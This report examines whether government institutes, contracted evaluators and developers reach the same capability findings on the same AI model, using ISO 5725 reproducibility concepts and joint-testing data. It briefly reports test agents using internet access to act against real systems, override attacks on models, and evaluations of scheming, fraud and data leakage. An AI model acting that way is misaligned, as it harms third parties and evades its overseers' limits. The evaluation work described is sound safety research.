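# Do different testing bodies get the same result on the same AI model, and could accreditation give their findings legal force?

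## Who tests frontier AI models, and what it means for two results to agree

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind products like ChatGPT. Their developers, several governments and a handful of specialist organizations test what these models can do. They focus mainly on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Such a test is called a *capability evaluation*, and its conclusion that a model can or cannot do something to a stated level is called a *capability finding*.

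Test findings already influence when a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds, and legislators have begun to attach legal duties to them. So it matters whether two organizations that test the same model reach the same finding. Chemists and engineers have long asked this about their own laboratories and have settled terms for answering it. AI evaluators can use the same terms, though their tests rarely meet the conditions attached to them.

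### The testing bodies and their access

A *testing body* is any organization that measures a model's capabilities, whether it is a government institute, an evaluator working under an agreement with the developer, or the developer itself. The findings each body can make depend a good deal on what it gets to test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes itself as the first state-backed organization devoted to testing frontier AI models. It often tests models before their release, but no law requires companies to provide them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the arrangement as dependent on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic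 declined to submit a model, for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI regained access after 17 days.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It did most of its published testing as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since been renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new name and mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier. The Decoder's *US government now has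 pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The administration finalized a wider voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

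The European Union's tester is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office can demand access to a model under the EU's AI Act. Singapore, Japan and South Korea also have government testers. All four testers have taken part in joint exercises with the British institute. One such exercise was meant to improve testing methods more than to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an account by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

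Contracted evaluators are mostly small and specialized. METR measures how well models work autonomously on long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Irregular tests cyber capabilities, and SecureBio tests knowledge of virology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for working with such evaluators. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready, or nearly ready, for public release. When a test requires it, OpenAI also gives them early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development), versions with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's written reasoning. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their reports to OpenAI for approval before publication. OpenAI offers all of them payment that never depends on the result, though some decline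 it.

Developers have the fullest access, since they hold the model and know how they trained it. Occasionally, few others can run a test. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few organizations outside the large developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

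These differences in access can affect whether results agree, because an evaluator with an early checkpoint and an institute with the finished product may both report on "the same model" after testing different versions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, largely avoid this problem. CAISI and AISI have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models, and neither needed the developer's permission.

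### From a task to a finding

Before prompting a model, evaluators map a path by which some capability could lead to harm. From that path they derive a capability threshold, a level of ability that ought to trigger some action, and then they write tasks to test whether a model has reached it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this practice. A typical task for testing whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by itself is a "capture the flag" challenge. The evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. Open-ended written answers are harder to mark. AISI gives them to another language model along with a marking scheme written by subject experts, and checks that model's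 marks against those of human graders.

A language model only produces output, so it needs other software to attempt a task like this. That software, called the *harness*, consists of the prompts, the tools the model may use, its memory, the number of retries and the logic that controls them. Evaluators also call much of it scaffolding. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists further conditions that belong in the description of any tested system, such as whether the tester used a raw programming interface or a chat assistant, and the limit on tokens (units of text) or queries.

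Internet access is another such condition. AISI used to allow it in some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it, but in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October 2026 with tighter controls (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Even AISI's own cyber scores from before and after that change therefore come from different conditions.

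*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. They may reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards or build a better harness. Too little effort understates what the model can do, but nobody knows exactly how much is enough. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from claiming to reach the highest performance a determined user could get. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, they overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

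Evaluators end up with a number, such as the share of tasks the model completed, and turn it into a finding by comparing it with the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models, and with the threshold. The strength of the evidence behind a finding varies. AISI's 2024 plan ranged from automated tests, which take a few days, to several weeks of probing by specialists and trials of whether people perform better with the model's help. AISI warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and it thought the science was too young for any evaluation to certify a model as safe.

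### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of ISO 5725, provides the standard vocabulary for comparing laboratories. Two of its terms describe how closely results agree when the same method is applied to identical items. *Repeatability* is the agreement between independent results when the same operator works in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results when different operators work in different laboratories with different equipment.

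ISO's statistical model treats a single result as a sum of three terms: the general mean across laboratories, the particular laboratory's displacement from that mean, and the random error of that one run. When a laboratory repeats its test, the random error changes and the displacement does not. If the two vary independently, their variances add (a variance is the square of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread):

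**reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance**

A testing body can get consistent results across its own runs and still disagree with other bodies. Suppose an AI test is scored from 0 to 100. Each body's repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the bodies' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points around the general mean. The reproducibility variance is then 4 + 9 = 13, which gives a reproducibility standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If every body averaged a hundred runs, that figure would fall only to about 3.0, because averaging doesn't reduce an offset that is present in every run.

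The *reproducibility limit* is the distance within which two single results from different laboratories should fall 95 percent of the time, so a larger gap needs explaining. The difference between two independent results has twice the variance of either one, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the center. The limit is therefore 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the reproducibility standard deviation. With the figures above, it is roughly 10 points.

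To estimate these quantities for a real method, several laboratories each measure the same sample several times. The second part of ISO's standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), sets out this design. According to the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute, the basic design applies only to methods that are already standardized and in regular use in a number of laboratories. Few AI evaluations would qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the field lacks technical standards, which makes results difficult to compare.

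The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes replication from open-ended assessment. In replication, an outside assessor reruns the developer's tests, ideally with identical prompts and scoring. In an open-ended assessment, the assessor uses its own methods. Only replication measures reproducibility in ISO's sense. Agreement between open-ended assessments is arguably better evidence about the model, because different methods produced the same result. But if they disagree, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the method or the testing body is responsible.

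### Agreement on the score, the ranking and the threshold

Two bodies can agree about a model's score, about how it ranks against other models, or about whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose three bodies test models X and Y, and a capability counts as dangerous at a score of 50. Bodies A and B use the same method, with the precision worked out above. Body C has built a stronger harness.

| Testing body | Model X | Model Y | Higher-scoring model | Does X reach 50? |
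|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 44 | X | Yes |
| B | 48 | 41 | X | No |
| C | 66 | 57 | X | Yes |

A's and B's scores for model X are 4 points apart, well within the 10-point limit, so they agree on the score. But A finds that X is over the line, and B finds that it is not. C agrees with A's finding, even though its score for X is 14 points higher than A's, too large a difference for ordinary scatter to explain.

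All three bodies put X ahead of Y, and rankings tend to stay the same when a difference between tests raises or lowers every model's score alike. Many published findings compare models in this way. For example, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But a harness that suits one developer's models better than another's could change the ranking as well as the scores.

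A and B can land on opposite sides of the threshold without either making a mistake. If X's general mean across bodies were exactly 50, two independent bodies would split half the time, however precise their method. With a mean of 52 and a reproducibility standard deviation of 3.6 points, and assuming a normal distribution, they would still split about 41 percent of the time. With a mean of 60, they would split less than once in a hundred. Better precision narrows the range of means where bodies are likely to split but cannot eliminate it. ISO similarly says that if random error could account for the gap between a single result and a specified value, the laboratory has not established a real difference. On these figures, neither A nor B has shown whether the model is above or below 50.

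A law that attaches duties to a finding needs testers to agree on whether a model reaches the threshold, because a developer either owes a duty or does not. If a statute required extra safeguards for every model that scored 50 or more, A's result would bind the developer of X and B's would not. Knowing that the two scores agreed within the reproducibility limit would not help a judge decide. A ranking would not help either, because a model's place among its rivals doesn't show whether it has reached a dangerous level. A developer free to choose its tester would also have a reason to choose B. ISO 5725 cannot settle the matter by itself, because its first part covers only results on a continuous scale and the legal question has a yes-or-no answer. Somebody has to decide in advance how to treat uncertainty near the threshold and whom it should favor.

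## What happened when government institutes tested the same model

The worked examples above used made-up standard deviations. Real ones for AI tests are scarce, but government institutes have supplied a few through joint exercises. Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The models in its exercises are now old, so their scores are not a guide to current AI. The members often divided the testing among themselves to save effort, so some of the exercises could not have measured a difference between institutes. The direct comparisons come from the first and latest exercises.

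### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US (later CAISI), the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They published their scores that November in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three ran GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the passage doesn't answer. Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, a multilingual one, so its results can't be compared across institutes. The network's members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them because they wanted to practice testing together.

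| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation between institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before joint debugging (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, which combines precision and recall) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

The three institutes' methods for GSM8K looked very similar. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and Singapore and the US used the same eight. Yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the American one. The model got one problem in ten wrong in Singapore's test, compared with about one in 28 in the American test.

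To find out why, the three teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and to output parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A low token limit can cut off a model that reasons step by step before it reaches an answer, and a parser built for a different format can miss an answer that is there. Either fault lowers the total score just as an arithmetic mistake would. The transcript shows that the model was right or was cut off, and comparing the code shows why this happened at one institute and not another. After this review, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

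The institutes did not publish the last column of the table, but it can be calculated from their scores. The first GSM8K scores average 93.7, and the individual scores are 3.8 below, 1.1 above and 2.7 above that average. The squares of these differences add up to 22.9. Dividing by two, one less than the number of institutes, gives a variance of 11.5, so the standard deviation is 3.4 points. The same steps give 0.9 points for GSM8K with Singapore's corrected score and 4.7 for SQuAD. Taken at face value, the GSM8K figures imply a reproducibility limit of about 9.4 points before debugging and 2.4 after.

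Three laboratories are far too few for a firm estimate of the standard deviation, though. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three results runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For GSM8K, the interval is 1.8 to 21 points before debugging and 0.5 to 5.5 points after. These intervals overlap, so the fall in the standard deviation is weak evidence that debugging helped. The better evidence is that the teams found and fixed particular faults.

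The lower standard deviation also makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was, because Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others. Testers who look for errors only when they disagree will tend to end up agreeing, whether or not the majority was right. The parser fault was real in this case, but an institute testing alone would have had no reason to suspect it and would have reported 89.9. The standard deviation before debugging is therefore more relevant to anyone relying on a single tester.

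The SQuAD scores differ because the institutes, while following the same broad strategy, deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered. The UK and Singapore institutes both used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, but the UK gave the model no examples and Singapore gave it four. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning prescriptive instructions to this benchmark. It scored 9.4 points higher than the UK institute. Because the methods differed, the 4.7-point figure is not a reproducibility standard deviation, since it combines the effect of the prompts with any effect of the institutes. The GSM8K figure does not strictly qualify either, because only two of the three institutes used the same examples. The SQuAD figure may still be a fair guide to how much results vary when institutes work separately, because each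 then chooses its own prompts.

The UK institute gave an error of ± 0.4 points for its score, and the US institute gave ± 0.3. The institutes did not define these errors, but if they are independent standard errors, the difference between the two scores should have a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 points. The actual difference was almost 19 times as large. Each institute had measured quite precisely how the model did with that institute's prompt, but ± 0.3 greatly understates the uncertainty about how well Llama 3.1 reads.

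### Ten languages, mostly one tester

For the second exercise, in February 2025, the members agreed in advance how to prompt the model in the cyber tests, and they divided up the work. The UK ran both cyber benchmarks on Mistral Large, an open-weight French model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It ran Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ten times each in English and Korean, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts ten times. Other members then read the logs, and the common format saved them a good deal of time. Because only the UK ran the benchmarks, the exercise could not show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

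Singapore also ran the main multilingual tests, on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. These tests measured safeguards rather than capability. The score was the share of acceptable responses to prompts that invited the model to, for example, help with a crime or reveal private information. According to Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones. Both kept Singapore's settings and made only slight changes to the inference environment (the hardware and software that run the model). This is close to ISO's definition of reproducibility and could have produced the best data of the series, but the chapters on Japanese and Mandarin do not show the repeat scores alongside Singapore's.

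Japan's and Singapore's results are hard to compare. In Japan's runs, attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded 63.7 percent of the time against one of the two models, and so failed about 36 percent of the time. Singapore rated around 50 percent of results in this category acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The gap could come from the inference environment or from the scoring, since Japan scored its own runs automatically while Singapore's headline figures rest on human judgment.

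The exercise produced good evidence that results depend heavily on who or what marks the responses. Singapore had a third language model mark every response as acceptable or not, then had native speakers do the same. The model and the speakers disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. They often disagreed because the judge model accepted a response for its opening warning, even though harmful advice followed.

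Japan's institute published the full breakdown for 400 responses from each model. For the first model, the judge accepted 359 and the human annotators 319, giving scores of 90 and 80 percent. For the second, the judge accepted 389 and the humans 370, a difference of about 5 points. The gap between the two models was therefore smaller by the judge's count, at 7.5 points, than by the human count, at nearly 13. The real disagreement between judge and humans may have been larger, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and the Japanese team recommended hiding them in future.

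Human markers can also cause results to differ. Over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had given a different answer, so the markers could account for up to a fifth. Canada's team found that one prompt about the copyright of *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. If national institutes mark by national law, two of them can correctly mark the same response differently.

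### The agent exercise of July 2025

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that plan, use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. One strand tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and a second tested their hacking ability. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

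Singapore again ran the main tests in the first strand, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. France and Korea used other models or settings, so their runs weren't replications of Singapore's tests. Two judge models and human annotators graded what the agents did. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23 percent. The other disagreed on 23 to 41 percent, with an average of about 28 percent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

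Some of these disputes were more about the rules than the facts. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, but some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished. The agents' average pass rates were only 46 and 23 percent, and about a quarter of the verdicts were in dispute, so an institute that used only a judge model could have published quite a different safety record for the same agents.

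In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members did so. They tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. All three used the same baseline settings of ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) of 0.7. Each institute then varied different settings.

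To work out which settings mattered, the institutes used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute. Their model treats the number of successes on each task as a draw from a distribution whose average depends on the conditions. In outline:

**log-odds of success = task (within its benchmark) + model + temperature + model × temperature + prompt + tools + token limit**

Each term on the right raises or lowers the chance of success, and the multiplied term allows temperature to affect the two models differently. Tasks from the same benchmark share information, so a few odd results on one task don't distort the whole. The equation has no term for the institute that ran the test, so it doesn't estimate how much results differed between institutes. Adding one afterward would not be enough, because each institute varied different settings. If one institute ran all the high-temperature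 tests with a faulty setup, the fault would look like an effect of temperature. The common baseline runs were the natural place to compare institutes, but the analysis uses them to compare models and settings.

Within those limits, the choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, but the confidence intervals were wide, so the tests could have missed real effects. Model E's average on InterCode fell from 67.5 to 62 percent with one different prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5 to 50.8 percent with another. These drops were about as large as the gaps that had worried the institutes in the pilot. When the institutes removed the Python tool, the agents mostly found workarounds, but their token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tighter token limit, they might well have failed more tasks.

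Higher temperatures lowered one model's scores but not the other's, and the published findings are inconsistent about which model was affected. The detailed results repeatedly identify Model E, whose average score fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The list of key findings at the end names Model F instead, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. The detailed results are more likely right, since they also include an explanation. Model F ran with two further settings that exclude improbable words, while Model E ran without them. The two models were therefore not tested under equal conditions, even at the same temperature.

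Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no further successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

An institute's result could depend heavily on how it counted repeated attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that reports the average success rate will put it at about 20 percent. An institute that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has an 89 percent chance of counting it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Two institutes with the same logs will therefore seem to contradict each other unless they agree on the measure beforehand.

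The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or dead network connections, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. In one InterCode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A common test suite can reduce the spread between laboratories' results, but institutes that share a faulty task will all get the same wrong result. This is why ISO 5725 treats trueness separately from precision.

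### Singapore and Korea, 2026

In June 2026 the Singapore and Korea institutes published the closest thing so far to a proper comparison of two testers evaluating agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) covers 12 office scenarios, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent has to email meeting notes to a business partner without revealing that its own company is thinking of suing that partner. The institutes tested the same three models and ran each scenario ten times per model. They used the same pass criteria and the same fourth model to mark the results.

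Each institute built its own harness, however. Singapore used in-house software and stopped a run after 60 steps. Korea used Inspect, the British institute's open-source framework, and stopped after 150 messages. These limits are not directly comparable, since one step can take several messages. Both institutes had a language model play the human user. In Singapore's setup this model talked with the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call it as a tool. The institutes kept these differences on purpose to see whether they would affect the findings.

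The strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) | 1.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) | 23.3 |
| Singapore's six | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 3.3 |
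| Korea's six | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 1.4 |
| Korea's six | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 4.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 0.9 |

Five of the six pairs agree well. With about 60 runs on each side, chance alone would give each gap a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 9 points, and these five gaps are all smaller than that. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is about 2.6 times the standard deviation expected from chance. Chance would produce a gap that extreme somewhere among six comparisons only about 6 percent of the time. The standard deviation between two laboratories is their gap divided by √2, here 16.5 points, and run-to-run variation would explain only about 6 of those points. An estimate from two laboratories is even less reliable than one from three. Still, if a rule had required an agent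 to get at least half its runs fully right, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

Nearly all of that gap lies in correctness, since Model B handled data safely almost every time in both institutes' runs of these scenarios. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the scores varied despite their efforts to align the two environments, and they take this as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built pipelines. They do not trace Model B's gap to a cause. The pilot teams found the cause of theirs by going through each other's code and logs, and the same exercise would be well worth doing here.

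The published counts explain most of one smaller difference, which comes from Singapore's scoring decision to exclude unfinished runs. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios because they hit the step limit, so its totals there fall short of 60. Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted those 17 as failures, its rates for Models A, B and C would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, against Korea's 20.0, 31.7 and 18.3. The largest gap on Korea's scenarios would then shrink from 4.7 points to 1.7.

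On Korea's scenarios, the two institutes got different rankings when models were compared by the share of individual correctness criteria they met. Model B came first, C second and A last in Singapore's runs, while A came first, B second and C last in Korea's. Singapore's missing runs may account for part of this difference. Model B was the safest in both institutes' runs of both sets of scenarios, so that finding seems more reliable.

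The marking had improved. People at the two institutes checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge model on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 18 of 408 in Korea's. The earlier exercises had asked judges for broad verdicts on whether behavior was acceptable, but this time the institutes wrote 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). The disagreement rates are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because a judge can get most criteria right and still misjudge a run as a whole. But they are low enough that marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

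### What the network now recommends

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's first guidance for outside evaluators but announces no new joint exercise. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), makes a distinction that would have helped in the pilot. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders, while prompts and settings may vary with the purpose, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Under that rule, the SQuAD prompts were a legitimate choice and Singapore's first GSM8K parser was a defect.

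The guidance also tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider and every setting, so that others can trace a discrepancy later. Providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model, for example with its numbers rounded to save computing power, and this is hard to spot from scores. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate any large discrepancy. This will catch real faults, as it did with Singapore's parser. But if an evaluator investigates only when its score differs from the developer's, its results will drift toward the developer's, and agreement between them will be weaker as independent confirmation.

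The guidance does not cover agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them. NAAIMES leaves scaffolding design and agent reliability to other documents for now, and its members plan to address agents next.

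## How developers' results compare with those of outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the score, unlike the institutes that tested Llama and Mistral in the joint exercises, so its figures most need checking. The simplest check is to compare them with an outsider's figures for the same model on the same test, but few such pairs are public.

### How often both sides report

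*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporter, only 180 had results from both a developer and an outsider, which is 0.36 percent of all pairings.

The results come from a community repository called Every Eval Ever. Its contributors convert the logs of common testing software, scrape leaderboards and enter other results directly. Reuel and colleagues then match the different names sources use for the same model or benchmark. Mistakes in this step can distort the count. If the software splits one benchmark into two, it hides the fact that two parties reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. It can also merge two benchmarks into one,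 which creates a false disagreement.

The corpus is also incomplete. It covers only language models, leans toward English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and omits any result that nobody scraped or contributed. Outsiders may well have tested some of the models that appear to have only a developer's score. The 98.2 percent figure is therefore best read as a measure of what a reader can easily find, and the true share may be lower.

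Outside evaluators report most of the results for well-known models, but seldom on the same benchmarks as the developer. The corpus has 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organizations, and only 27 come from its developer, OpenAI. Of the 401 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge, 383 have scores only from outsiders, 6 only from the developer and 12 from both. Results that only the developer has reported are most common on agentic benchmarks, where they make up 15.1 percent of model-benchmark pairings, compared with 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. This gap matters because agentic tests are the ones that show whether a model can carry out something like a cyberattack by itself.

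For the 180 pairings that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, Reuel and colleagues checked whether each side had recorded the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are just the temperature and the token limit. On average, developers' entries included 0.0 percent of these settings, and outside evaluators' entries included 16.6 percent.

The zero probably exaggerates the developers' secrecy, because logs from testing software include the settings, while a score copied from a company's announcement does not, even if the company gave them in a footnote. The outside evaluators' figure is also poor. Across the whole corpus, 96.5 percent of results lack at least one of the basic settings, and no agentic result includes the evaluation plan and limits that a rerun would also need. OpenAI accepts that this information matters, and its *Helping build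 shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models should disclose, including the system tested, the harness, the elicitation methods and the resources available.

Reuel and colleagues also measured how often reporters disagree, counting any difference in score above 5 percent as a divergence. Of the 900 or so pairings with several reporters, 7.2 percent contain a divergence. Among the 181 groups in which different organizations had scores on the same metric, 94, or 51.9 percent, diverged. The second rate is more informative because the first seems to count pairings whose scores couldn't be compared as agreements.

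Neither rate shows that developers and outsiders disagree half the time, because both also cover pairs of outsiders, which make up most of the pairings. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance. On GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, a five-point gap is only about ten questions, while on a test of 10,000 it is 500. The rate also varies a lot between benchmarks. Two or more organizations have reported MMLU-Pro scores for 166 models, and only 6 entries diverge between organizations. Some of that agreement may come from one site repeating another's number.

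### What happens when somebody reruns a published test

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Every Eval Ever*. They reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project that began at Stanford, on three small open-weight models from 2023: Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. HELM is itself an outside evaluator, so this didn't check any developer's results. The conditions were closer to a best case for reproducing a result, because the weights, the test recipes and the official item-by-item records were all available.

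Batzner and colleagues compared scores on individual questions rather than total scores. They gave each question a digital fingerprint based on its exact prompt and first correct answer, used the fingerprints to match questions in the official and local records, and counted how often the two scores for a question were identical. The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons, which covered three models on 14 benchmarks.

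All three failures were on one benchmark, Entity-Matching, which tests whether models can tell if two product listings describe the same item. HELM draws 1,000 examples at random from a larger table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. But a newer version of a common data-handling library ordered the table's rows differently, so the same seed picked 1,000 entirely different examples. Their identification numbers still matched because HELM assigns them by position, so anyone who paired the records by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

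The largest disagreement among the matched comparisons was for Pythia on a synthetic reasoning test. Each of the model's answers began with a line break, which the test used as the signal to stop. The software cut everything after it, leaving blank answers and an official score of zero. In the local rerun, which used a different serving system, the text was kept and some answers earned marks. A reader of the leaderboard would have wrongly attributed the zero to the model.

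On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the two sets of scores agreed on about 92 percent of items for every model. Nothing need have gone wrong there. The recipe tells the model to answer with a good deal of randomness, so two runs will sometimes differ. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right in any one run, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail:

**chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²**

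Agreement is 92 percent when *p* is 4 percent, but only 50 percent when *p* is 50 percent. Batzner and colleagues show that agreement rises if some questions are harder than others. The official records also held one answer per question, while the local ones held five, so the two sides weren't measuring quite the same thing.

The team couldn't explain some smaller differences that remained, mostly for Pythia. If such differences persist even when everything is open, an outsider who doesn't know a developer's settings has little hope of finding out why their score for a closed model differs from the developer's.

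### How large the gaps can be

The best-known mismatch involves an older model, Meta's LLaMA 65B. It scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with HELM's software and 48.8 with another harness, according to Batzner and colleagues. More recent models show gaps of similar size:

| Model and benchmark | Scores (%) | Difference in setup | Does the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MATH-500 | 98.9 (Artificial Analysis); 84.7 (LLM Stats) | Unexplained | Yes, from almost perfect to 15 percent wrong |
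| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro | 61.8 (Arcadia Impact); 20.9 (Hugging Face) | Possibly a different size of model | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 77.8 (Claude Code); 42.2 (CORE-Agent) | Harness | Yes, its ranking against Opus 4.1 reverses |
| GPT-5.4, CocoaBench | 45.1 (Codex); 36.6 (Cocoa Agent) | Harness | No, it leads every model tested with the same harness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, CocoaBench | 25.5 (Claude Code); 34.0 (OpenClaw) | Harness | Yes, it moves from below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30.7 to above it |

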